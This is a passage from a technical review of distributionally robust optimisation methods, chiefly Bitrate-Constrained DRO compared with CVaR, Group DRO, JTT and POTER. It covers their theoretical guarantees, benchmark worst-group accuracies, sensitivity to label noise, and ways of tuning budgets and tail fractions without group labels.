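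BR-DRO can use either of two penalties. The ℓ₂ penalty is proportional to the squared length of the adversary's parameter vector φ. This fits the theory well. If the prior over φ is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s in every direction, and ν is the same distribution centred on φ, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi) = \frac{\lVert\varphi\rVert^2}{2s^2}$$

With s = 1, a parameter vector of length 3 costs 4.5 nats, or about 6.5 bits. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

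The other penalty is an *information bottleneck*. The adversary first turns each example into a noisy code, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and computes the weight from this code. The penalty is the divergence of the code's distribution from a standard normal. For a code with a single number, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big)$$

nats, averaged over the examples. A code with μ = 0 and σ = 1 costs nothing because it carries no information about the example.

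This penalty measures how much information the code carries about each example, not the description length of the rule. To mark a set that makes up 4% of the data, a code must carry about 0.24 bits per example, whether the set is a random collection or a simple group. Marking land backgrounds in Waterbirds takes more, about 0.83 bits, because they make up 74% of the images. The bottleneck therefore limits how much the weights can vary between examples but doesn't favour simple groups over contrived ones of the same size. Any such preference has to come from the network that computes the code and from the features it receives.

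### What the theory guarantees

The generalisation theorem in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* bounds how far the trained model's constrained worst-case risk can lie above the lowest possible value. It assumes that the loss lies between 0 and M and that small changes in the model's d parameters cause only small changes in the loss. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

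$$\frac{M}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma+d\log n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where γ is in nats.

The γ term comes from bounding the sampling error of many weighting rules at once. For one rule fixed in advance, the average over n examples differs from the true average by about √(log(1/δ)/n). For the estimates to hold for all K rules, each can have a failure probability of only δ/K, which adds log K under the root. The *PAC-Bayes* method extends this argument to distributions over rules and replaces log K with KL(ν‖π). The argument fails if the prior π depends on the training data, because the rules could then have been chosen to fit the sample.

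Allowing all 3²⁰ feature groups requires a γ of 22 nats. At α = 0.05, the γ term contributes about 0.94M with 10,000 examples and 0.094M with a million. For a large network, the d log n term is far larger than either.

The theorem doesn't show that BR-DRO needs less data than CVaR. Curi and colleagues' bound for CVaR also shrinks like 1/√n, and it has no term for the adversary's complexity because a single threshold determines which examples that adversary selects. The error bound for Duchi and colleagues' smooth input-only adversary shrinks only like n^(−1/(d+1)) for d input features, so limiting the adversary's information makes more difference in that comparison.

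A separate result concerns *excess risk*, which compares a model with the best possible model for the same weighting. For a class of weightings 𝒲, write R_w(θ) for the weighted loss E_P[wℓ]. The worst-case excess risk is

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{W}}(\theta) = \max_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\Big[R_w(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}R_w(\theta')\Big]$$

Excess risk is a useful measure of pessimism because it excludes noise that no model could predict. But *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* measures it over the constrained class of weightings, and removing weightings from a class can lower the maximum but not raise it.

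The two bird classifiers from the start of the report illustrate this. Model A makes 10 errors on 950 common photographs and 30 on 50 rare ones. Model B makes 47 and 3. If these are the only available models, their worst-case excess risks are:

| Weightings in the class | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original proportions only | 0 | 0.01 |
| Original proportions and an equal split | 0.25 | 0.01 |
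| All of these and the rare group alone | 0.54 | 0.01 |

Model A's predictions are the same in every row, but it appears perfect against the weakest adversary, as would any model that ERM selects. A low excess risk over 𝒲(γ) therefore indicates robustness only if the shifts that occur in practice belong to 𝒲(γ), which the method assumes. To compare BR-DRO fairly with CVaR, we need to evaluate both on the same groups.

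The convergence guarantee assumes that the loss is convex in θ. The objective is then convex for the learner and linear in the adversary's weights. Let A_T and B_T be the two players' *regrets* after T steps, meaning how much worse each has done than it would have with its best fixed choice in hindsight. The worst-case objective of the averaged model is then within (A_T + B_T)/T of the optimum. Standard gradient methods have regrets that grow like √T, so the gap shrinks like 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many steps. The guarantee doesn't cover the experiments, because neural networks don't have a convex loss and the adversary's features change while the classifier trains.

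### Worst-group accuracy

The table gives the worst-group accuracies from *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* in per cent. The last column shows how much of the gap between ERM and Group DRO the new method closes.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | BR-DRO | Group DRO | Gap closed by BR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.0 | 75.5 | 86.4 | 91.1 | 77% |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 88.4 | 82% |
| CivilComments | 57.2 | 60.2 | 68.9 | 70.0 | 91% |

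Without group labels in the training set, BR-DRO beat CVaR by 9 to 16 points on all three datasets, although the researchers used group labels in the validation data for tuning. This result is the best evidence for the method because the groups are the same for every method and don't depend on the adversary.

According to the abstract, BR-DRO "matches the performance of Group DRO" on datasets with group labels. This is fair for CivilComments, where the two differ by 1.1 points. But BR-DRO has a higher worst-group error on Waterbirds (13.6%, compared with 8.9% for Group DRO) and on CelebA (19.1%, compared with 11.6%). For long-tailed data, the claim in the abstract is only that BR-DRO matches CVaR.

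In the same experiments, JTT did as well as BR-DRO, reaching 86.6% on Waterbirds and 81.3% on CelebA. JTT trains again with extra weight on a first model's errors and doesn't limit how complicated that set of errors can be, so limiting information isn't the only way to get these gains. BR-DRO's weights also change gradually as the adversary learns, while CVaR selects a new tail at every step, so the accuracies don't separate the effect of the limit from the effect of steadier weights.

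The researchers examined the weights directly by treating the examples with the largest weights as a predicted minority. *Precision* is the share of these examples that belong to the real minority, and *recall* is the share of the real minority that they include. BR-DRO had higher precision and recall than CVaR on Waterbirds and CelebA, which supports the claim that the restricted adversary finds real groups more often.

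In the 1,000-point example, CVaR's tail of 60 contains 20 minority examples, so its precision and recall are both 33%. The adversary restricted to separating the minority from the rest would have 100% precision and recall. In real data, the highest possible precision depends on the size of the selected set. If the set contains a tenth of CelebA, even a perfect ranking has a precision of only 8.5% for blond men, because there are too few of them to fill the set.

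### Random label noise can follow a simple rule

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* gives randomly mislabelled examples as its main case of a contrived group. In its tests with randomly flipped labels, BR-DRO was more robust than CVaR. The bit count seems to explain this, since a random set of 40 examples takes 238 bits to list. But that figure applies only if nothing the adversary can see distinguishes the mislabelled examples from the rest.

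The adversary sees both the features and the recorded label. If the features show clearly that a bird is a landbird, the rule "looks like a landbird, recorded as a waterbird" selects mislabelled landbirds in just a few bits. Which labels are wrong may be random, but the mismatch between features and label is not. The earlier result for the 1,000-point example therefore depended on an adversary that couldn't see this mismatch:

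| What the adversary can select | Good classifier | Always 50:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Any examples (ordinary CVaR) | 1.63 | 0.69 |
| The minority or the rest | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| The minority, the rest, or examples whose label contradicts their features | 1.63 | 0.69 |

If the adversary in the last row can combine these sets, it selects the same tail as CVaR, and training again favours the uninformative classifier. Removing the label from the adversary's inputs would prevent this, but it would also make groups such as waterbirds on land harder to describe, because the rule would have to identify the bird from its features.

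*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a related difficulty. It studies *multicalibrated* predictors, which are correct on average within every group of a chosen class. When the rules that define the groups may use the outcome as well as the inputs, a perfectly multicalibrated predictor may not exist, because a group chosen after seeing the outcomes can consist only of cases where the prediction was wrong.

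Experiments with Group DRO show that restricting the adversary to a few simple groups doesn't make training safe from label noise. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped a share of the training labels at random and measured worst-group accuracy. The table gives their results for Group DRO in per cent.

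| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |

Specifying one of the four groups takes only 2 bits, yet accuracy fell by more than 34 points on both datasets. Part of the reason may be that flipping labels also changes the groups. If the recorded labels define the groups, flipping 30% of the labels in Waterbirds moves about 1,049 of the 3,498 landbirds on land into the group "waterbirds on land". Only about 39 of the 56 real waterbirds on land keep their correct label, so fewer than 4% of the group are really waterbirds. An adversary that upweights this group mostly trains the classifier on wrong labels.

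Jo and colleagues didn't test BR-DRO, so its accuracy under the same noise is unknown. But its adversary can use the same rule, "recorded as a waterbird, land background", so it could fail in the same way.

### Systematic mistakes and hard-to-describe minorities

Systematic labelling mistakes are an even clearer problem because they are simple to describe. The original Waterbirds labels are wrong for three species. Specifying any three of the 200 species in the source collection takes about 20 bits, however many photographs there are. If the adversary's features can distinguish species, the mislabelled ones look just like a neglected minority, with a short description and a high loss. A limit low enough to exclude them would also exclude real groups that need 20 bits.

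The opposite mistake is to exclude a real minority because it takes too many bits to describe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 defendants belong to a group that can't be identified from the recorded data. Singling them out takes log₂ of 1000-choose-50, or about 282 bits, which is more than the 40 random labelling mistakes took. No budget can admit this group while excluding random sets of the same size, because they all take the same number of bits to describe under the prior.

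In practice a group often leaves a partial trace. Suppose all 50 people live in a neighbourhood of 200 that the adversary can describe. They make up a quarter of the neighbourhood, so if losses are never negative, their average loss is at most four times the neighbourhood's:

$$R_g(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{0.25}\,R_{\text{neighbourhood}}(\theta)$$

If the error rate in the neighbourhood is 10%, then the group's error rate is at most 40%. The adversary also can't upweight the 50 in the group without upweighting their 150 neighbours, so the group may get little extra weight if the model works well for the neighbours.

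Because the usual benchmarks define their groups by simple features, the good results on them show only how BR-DRO performs when its assumption holds.

### A second test with stronger networks

Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) tested BR-DRO again in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*. Amrith Setlur, the first author of the BR-DRO paper, also co-wrote this one, so it is not an independent replication. On Waterbirds, they ran all the methods on a pre-trained vision transformer instead of the ResNet-50 used in earlier work. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations where the comparison is close.

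| Method | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.4 ± 1.4 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 |
| JTT | 85.9 ± 2.5 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 |
| BR-DRO | 86.7 ± 1.3 | 68.5 ± 0.8 | 68.9 |
| Regularised multitask training | 87.5 ± 2.7 | 69.7 ± 1.5 | 68.2 |
| Group DRO | 93.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

BR-DRO's accuracy on Waterbirds was almost the same as in the original paper, but ERM's was 14 points higher than it was there, so BR-DRO closed only 15% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO, compared with 77% in the original. On MultiNLI, it closed about 9%. The result on CivilComments is much better, but the 68.9% is identical to the original figure, so it may not come from a new experiment.

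The multitask method in the table trains the classifier without an adversary. The classifier learns to predict labels and to reconstruct hidden parts of its inputs, with a penalty on large values in the layer that both tasks share. The method slightly outperformed BR-DRO on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, although the differences are close to the variation between runs.

The benefit of reweighting can depend heavily on whether the network is pre-trained. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained on Waterbirds from scratch, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 49.9% and ERM 10.1%. With pre-training, the difference was half a percentage point. They didn't run BR-DRO from scratch, but the JTT results suggest that large gains over a weak ERM baseline may not carry over to stronger networks.

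### Later methods that use clean examples

Several later methods deal with label noise by using other information, usually a small set of examples with reliable labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small group-labelled set to choose the weights of the other training examples. In an experiment that added wrong labels to those other examples, almost all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero, and worst-group accuracy hardly changed. A high loss alone doesn't increase an example's weight, because the weights depend on whether training on the example improves performance on the group-labelled set.

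*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) uses the labels of nearby examples to make group-robust training less sensitive to noise. It assumes that every label has the same chance, below one half, of being wrong, so most of an example's neighbours should have the correct label.

Noise concentrated in a minority breaks this assumption. Jo and colleagues tested KNN-RAD, a method that corrects labels using nearest neighbours, by flipping labels only in the minority groups. With 10% of these labels flipped, its worst-group accuracy was 88.1% on Waterbirds and 79.4% on CelebA. With 60% flipped, it was only 7.5% and 63.7%. At 60%, about 34 of the 56 waterbirds on land are labelled as landbirds. Most of this group's training labels are then wrong, and a method needs outside evidence to discover the mistake.

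Their own method, POTER, gets this evidence from validation examples with clean labels and known groups. It has no adversary and sets its weights once, before the classifier trains:

1. Build a reference set in which the minority groups are common.
2. Within each recorded class, calculate the cheapest way to move the training distribution onto the reference set, where the cost is the squared distance between image features.
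3. Find each training example's potential f_i, which measures how the total cost would change if that example had more weight.
4. Give the example a weight proportional to e^(−f_i/τ), where τ controls how unequal the weights are, and train with ERM.

A landbird on land that is mislabelled as a waterbird has a high loss, so CVaR would upweight it. POTER gives it a low weight because its features are far from those of the reference examples for the waterbird class, which are waterbirds on land. On the original Waterbirds data, waterbirds on land received about 10 times the average weight.

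With 30% of all labels flipped, POTER's worst-group accuracy was 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA, compared with 52.2% and 54.8% for Group DRO. With 60% of minority labels flipped, POTER's was 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA. However, POTER starts with clean validation examples of the groups that matter, so it would not help a minority that is missing from the validation set.

A separate line of work limits the capacity of the correction instead of the adversary. LEIA, from *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), limits the rank of the change it makes to a trained model. It needs no group labels for training. In the comparison by Jo and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy was 90.7% on Waterbirds, 85.0% on CelebA and 72.9% on CivilComments. On coloured handwritten digits, where a quarter of the labels are wrong by design, it reached only 56.0%,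 compared with 73.1% for Group DRO and 72.5% for POTER.

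## Choosing the tail fraction and the constraint without group labels

POTER sets its weights using validation examples with known groups. Methods that train without group labels usually need such examples too, because each has at least one setting that the training data can't determine: the tail fraction α in CVaR, the trimmed share ε in DORO, or the strength of the constraint on the adversary.

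For any given model, the CVaR loss never rises as α grows, the DORO risk never rises as ε grows, and the worst case in BR-DRO never rises as the information budget shrinks. Choosing these settings to minimise the training objective would therefore always give the least protection, which for CVaR means α = 1, or ERM. Validation data from the same distribution don't help by themselves, because the settings depend on which groups will matter later, and that can't be inferred from the losses.

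### The best tail fraction on CelebA

The CVaR guarantee suggests setting α to the smallest group's share of the data, which on CelebA is about 0.8% (blond men). But when Zhai and colleagues trained both versions of DORO with ε = 0.01 and different values of α, worst-group accuracy peaked at α = 0.25 and was lower at α = 0.3. The best α was also far above 0.8% for CVaR and chi-square DRO without trimming, and average accuracy generally rose with α.

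Setting α = 0.25 protected the worst group best in practice, but the theoretical guarantee at this value is very weak for a group as small as blond men. For non-negative losses and clean data, it ensures only that their risk is at most about 29 times the CVaR.

The batch size may explain part of this. After DORO drops 4 examples from a batch of 400, a tail fraction of 0.0085 leaves about 3 examples to train on, while 0.25 leaves 99. Label noise may also contribute. Without trimming, if 0.5% of the examples are mislabeled, they could fill 59% of the smaller tail but only 2% of the larger one. A very small α can also fall below the model's error rate, in which case some misclassified examples contribute nothing to the CVaR loss.

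In practice, α controls how strongly training concentrates on high losses. Its best value can be close to the smallest group's share of the data but need not be, so knowing that share isn't enough to set α. In the JTT experiments, the best α for CVaR on CelebA was exactly the share of blond men, whereas Zhai and colleagues chose 0.1. The two papers used different networks and group definitions, and their worst-group accuracies were similar.

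Results are just as sensitive to the trimmed share, ε. With α fixed at 0.2, worst-group accuracy for both versions of DORO rose with ε up to 0.005 and then fell, while average accuracy declined slightly. Raising ε from 0.005 to 0.01 increases the number of examples discarded per batch from 2 to 4, and the average batch contains fewer than 4 blond men.

Zhai and colleagues' own settings cast doubt on their suggestion that this peak reflects CelebA's noise level. The best combination for chi-square DORO was α = 0.25 with ε = 0.01, and if the best ε changes with α or the divergence, it can't simply measure how many labels are wrong.

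Wen and Yang similarly found that performance rose and then fell as the budget of their diffusion-based adversary increased. A small budget kept the adversary too close to the training data, and a large one trained the model for irrelevant distributions.

### Group labels on the validation set

Researchers usually use group labels to find the best settings for methods that train without them. Zhai and colleagues call this an oracle strategy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that every method in its comparison uses group information to choose the final model, including those that train without it.

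Chen and colleagues, studying contaminated data, chose each method's budget by worst-group validation accuracy but chose the epoch by the lowest average loss. One of their methods, which adds a smoothed maximum of the individual losses to the average loss, reached an average test accuracy of 89.9% but a worst-group accuracy of only 18.5%. Using group labels to select a model can't help much if no candidate model does well on the worst group.

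For BR-DRO, the researchers tuned the adversary's learning rate, its threshold and the strength of the information-bottleneck penalty. They tuned on worst-group validation accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and on validation data from a shifted distribution for FMoW and Camelyon17. They chose a penalty strength of 0.1 on Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.02 on CivilComments, and 0.005 on FMoW and Camelyon17, so a user with a new dataset would have to choose from at least a 20-fold range. The threshold they chose corresponded to the top 5% of examples on Waterbirds and CelebA, again well above the smallest groups' shares of 1.2% and 0.85%.

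They also measured how much the labels matter. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent when none, 2% or 10% of the minority validation examples had group labels. With no group labels, they selected by average accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, none | Waterbirds, 2% | Waterbirds, 10% | CelebA, none | CelebA, 2% | CelebA, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 63.9 | 65.8 | 74.1 | 33.6 | 40.4 | 63.2 |
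| JTT | 62.7 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 42.1 | 68.3 | 80.3 |
| BR-DRO, bottleneck | 69.3 | 77.6 | 84.9 | 52.4 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
| BR-DRO, ℓ₂ | 68.9 | 75.2 | 86.1 | 55.8 | 63.5 | 80.4 |

BR-DRO was the best method without group labels, but its accuracy on Waterbirds was slightly below the 71.0% that ERM reached in the main comparison. A few labels helped a lot on CelebA, where labelling 2% of the minority examples raised the bottleneck version's accuracy by almost 19 points.

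### What happens when the labels are missing

Zhai and colleagues tested three rules for choosing the epoch on CelebA without group labels: the highest average validation accuracy, the lowest CVaR, or the lowest CVaR after trimming. The table compares the resulting worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, with those from selection using group labels. The DRO methods used α = 0.2, and DORO used ε = 0.005.

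| Training method | Group labels | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest trimmed CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 44.5 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 38.8 |
| CVaR with DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Chi-square DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 23.6 |

When group labels were used to choose the epoch, CVaR with DORO was 18 points ahead of ERM in worst-group accuracy. Without them, ERM had the highest worst-group accuracy under all three selection rules. Chi-square DRO lost more than 40 points at the epoch with the highest average accuracy. This comparison may understate the problem, because the rules chose only the epoch, and the values of α and ε for CVaR with DORO still came from a search that used group labels.

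Choosing the model with the lowest validation CVaR fails because a model with a lower CVaR can still do worse on its worst group, as in the example of the two bird classifiers.

Zhai and colleagues argue that if the groups can be anything, no rule for choosing a model without group labels can be provably better than choosing the one with the highest average accuracy. In the bird example, model A makes 40 errors and model B makes 50, so B gets at least 10 photographs wrong that A gets right. If those photographs are a group, B's worst-group accuracy is 0%, and a rule that chose B was wrong to do so.

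But a set defined by one model's mistakes is a contrived group, so the argument does not exclude rules that assume something about the groups, such as that they have simple descriptions. Zhai and colleagues likewise conclude that prior knowledge or reasonable assumptions are necessary.

### Using old adversaries to judge the model

Michel and colleagues take such an assumption from their learned adversary. Their *Minmax* rule for Parametric DRO judges each saved model against all the adversaries that arose during training:

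1. After each epoch, save the model and the adversary.
2. Calculate the weight that every saved adversary gives to each validation example.
3. Reject adversaries whose estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data exceeds log 10.
4. For each model, find the highest weighted validation loss under any remaining adversary, including the initial one, which weights all examples equally.
5. Choose the model for which this highest loss is lowest.

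Suppose one model has losses of 0.25, 0.90 and 0.70 under three adversaries, and another has losses of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60. If the first adversary weights all examples equally, its loss is the average loss, so selecting by average loss picks the first model. Minmax picks the second because its highest loss is 0.60, compared with 0.90 for the first.

Saving every model takes a lot of memory, so *Greedy-Minmax* keeps only the best one so far and compares it with each new model. It also keeps the weights that the adversaries assign to the validation examples, and these weights take much less memory than the adversaries themselves. To compare two hyperparameter settings, the method pools the adversaries from both training runs.

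The limit of log 10 acts like a tail fraction. An adversary that spreads its weight evenly over a share α of the data has a divergence of log(1/α), so the limit lets it select as little as a tenth of the data. Limits between log 5 and log 20 seemed to work on BiasedSST, the film-review dataset with the distractor "so ,". These correspond to shares from 20% down to 5%, although the smallest group makes up only about 2.5% of the data. The researchers needed group labels to check how well these limits worked.

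The next table gives worst-group validation accuracies (%) on BiasedSST. One column shows the effect of choosing when to stop training, and the other shows the effect of choosing among seven hyperparameter settings.

| Selection rule | When to stop | Which settings |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.0 | 31.0 |
| Minmax without the divergence limit | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Minmax | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| Greedy-Minmax | 32.2 | – |
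| Group labels | 51.0 | 38.3 |

For deciding when to stop training, Greedy-Minmax was far better than average accuracy but 19 points behind selection with group labels. That gap may be smaller, because the paper states that this comparison averaged the adversary's normalising factor over 5 batches, but the figures match the appendix's results for 10. For 5 batches, the appendix gives 44.7% for Greedy-Minmax and 50.4% for group labels, a gap of 5.7 points. For choosing settings, Minmax was less than 3 points behind group labels, well within the variation between runs.

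On the FDCL18 tweets, using group labels to choose when to stop training raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 19.6% to 34.1%. This 14.5-point gain exceeds Parametric DRO's lead of about 11 points over ERM when neither used group labels. When to stop training can therefore matter as much as which training method is used.

On DWMW17, the smaller set of tweets, using group labels to select the model lowered Parametric DRO's worst-group test accuracy to 63.1%, from 69.1% with Minmax. Small validation groups may be the reason. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 70% and the group has 50 validation examples, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the model with the best measured worst-group accuracy may have scored highest by chance.

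*ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports the same difficulty for algorithms that aim for a low loss in every group. Tuning for the worst group helped with enough data but was unreliable with small samples, where tuning for the overall loss was often safer. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) suggests averaging the accuracy of the three worst groups instead of using only the worst. In its tests with more diverse groups, this led to higher worst-group test accuracy. In one setting, even selecting by average accuracy did slightly better than selecting by the single worst group.

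### Budgets learned from data

Some recent methods replace manual tuning of the budget with an outer optimisation problem. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) penalises unequal group weights and chooses the penalty strength that minimises the worst-group validation loss. *Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes* searches for the sizes of several uncertainty sets, one over the group proportions and others within the groups. Both methods still require the groups to be defined.

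Clustering can supply estimated groups instead. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) evaluates models on true groups where they are available and on estimated groups otherwise. On the Adult census data, worst-group validation accuracy over estimated groups hardly changed across the tested values of one of the method's budgets. That budget may matter little on this dataset, or the clusters may have failed to separate the people it affects.

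Var-DRO does without groups altogether. Sravon, Mazumder and Ibrahim (2025), in *Adaptive Sample-Level Framework Motivated by Distributionally Robust Optimization with Variance-Based Radius Assignment*, give each training example its own budget, based on how much its loss fluctuates during training. If p_i is the example's original probability and q_i the adversary's, the budget ε_i limits their ratio:

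$$e^{-\epsilon_i} \le \frac{q_i}{p_i} \le e^{\epsilon_i}$$

With ε_i = 0.1, an example's weight can vary only between about 0.90 and 1.11, while ε_i = 0.5 allows 0.61 to 1.65. The adversary starts every example at its lower limit, then gives the remaining weight to the examples with the highest losses, up to their upper limits. The data determine which examples get larger budgets, but the user sets the maximum budget and the schedule on which it grows.

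Sravon and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 test images with added corruptions, and Waterbirds. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Test data | ERM | Kullback–Leibler DRO | Var-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5 | 86.7 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 57.4 | 54.6 | 59.3 |
| Waterbirds, all test images | 82.0 | 83.5 | 83.9 |

The improvement on corrupted images is modest, and the lead over Kullback–Leibler DRO on Waterbirds is only 0.4 points, with no error bars. The paper doesn't report worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, so it doesn't show that the budgets protect minorities. They might not protect a minority that the model consistently misclassifies, because the losses may be high but steady, and Var-DRO would then give those examples small budgets.

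Löhr and colleagues base the budget on how many similar training examples surround an input. They estimate the label probabilities from these neighbours and consider every distribution within a Kullback–Leibler ball around the estimate. The radius is log(1/a)/e(x), where e(x) is the similarity-weighted number of neighbours and a is a plausibility level between 0 and 1. With a = 0.1, the radius is 0.23 if e(x) is 10 and 0.0023 if it is 1,000, so predictions are more cautious where data are scarce.

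The user still has to choose a and the CVaR tail fraction. The budget also reflects uncertainty about the label at an input, which is different from the risk of neglecting a group. A minority whose inputs closely resemble the majority's would have many neighbours and therefore a small radius, even if the model were usually wrong about it.
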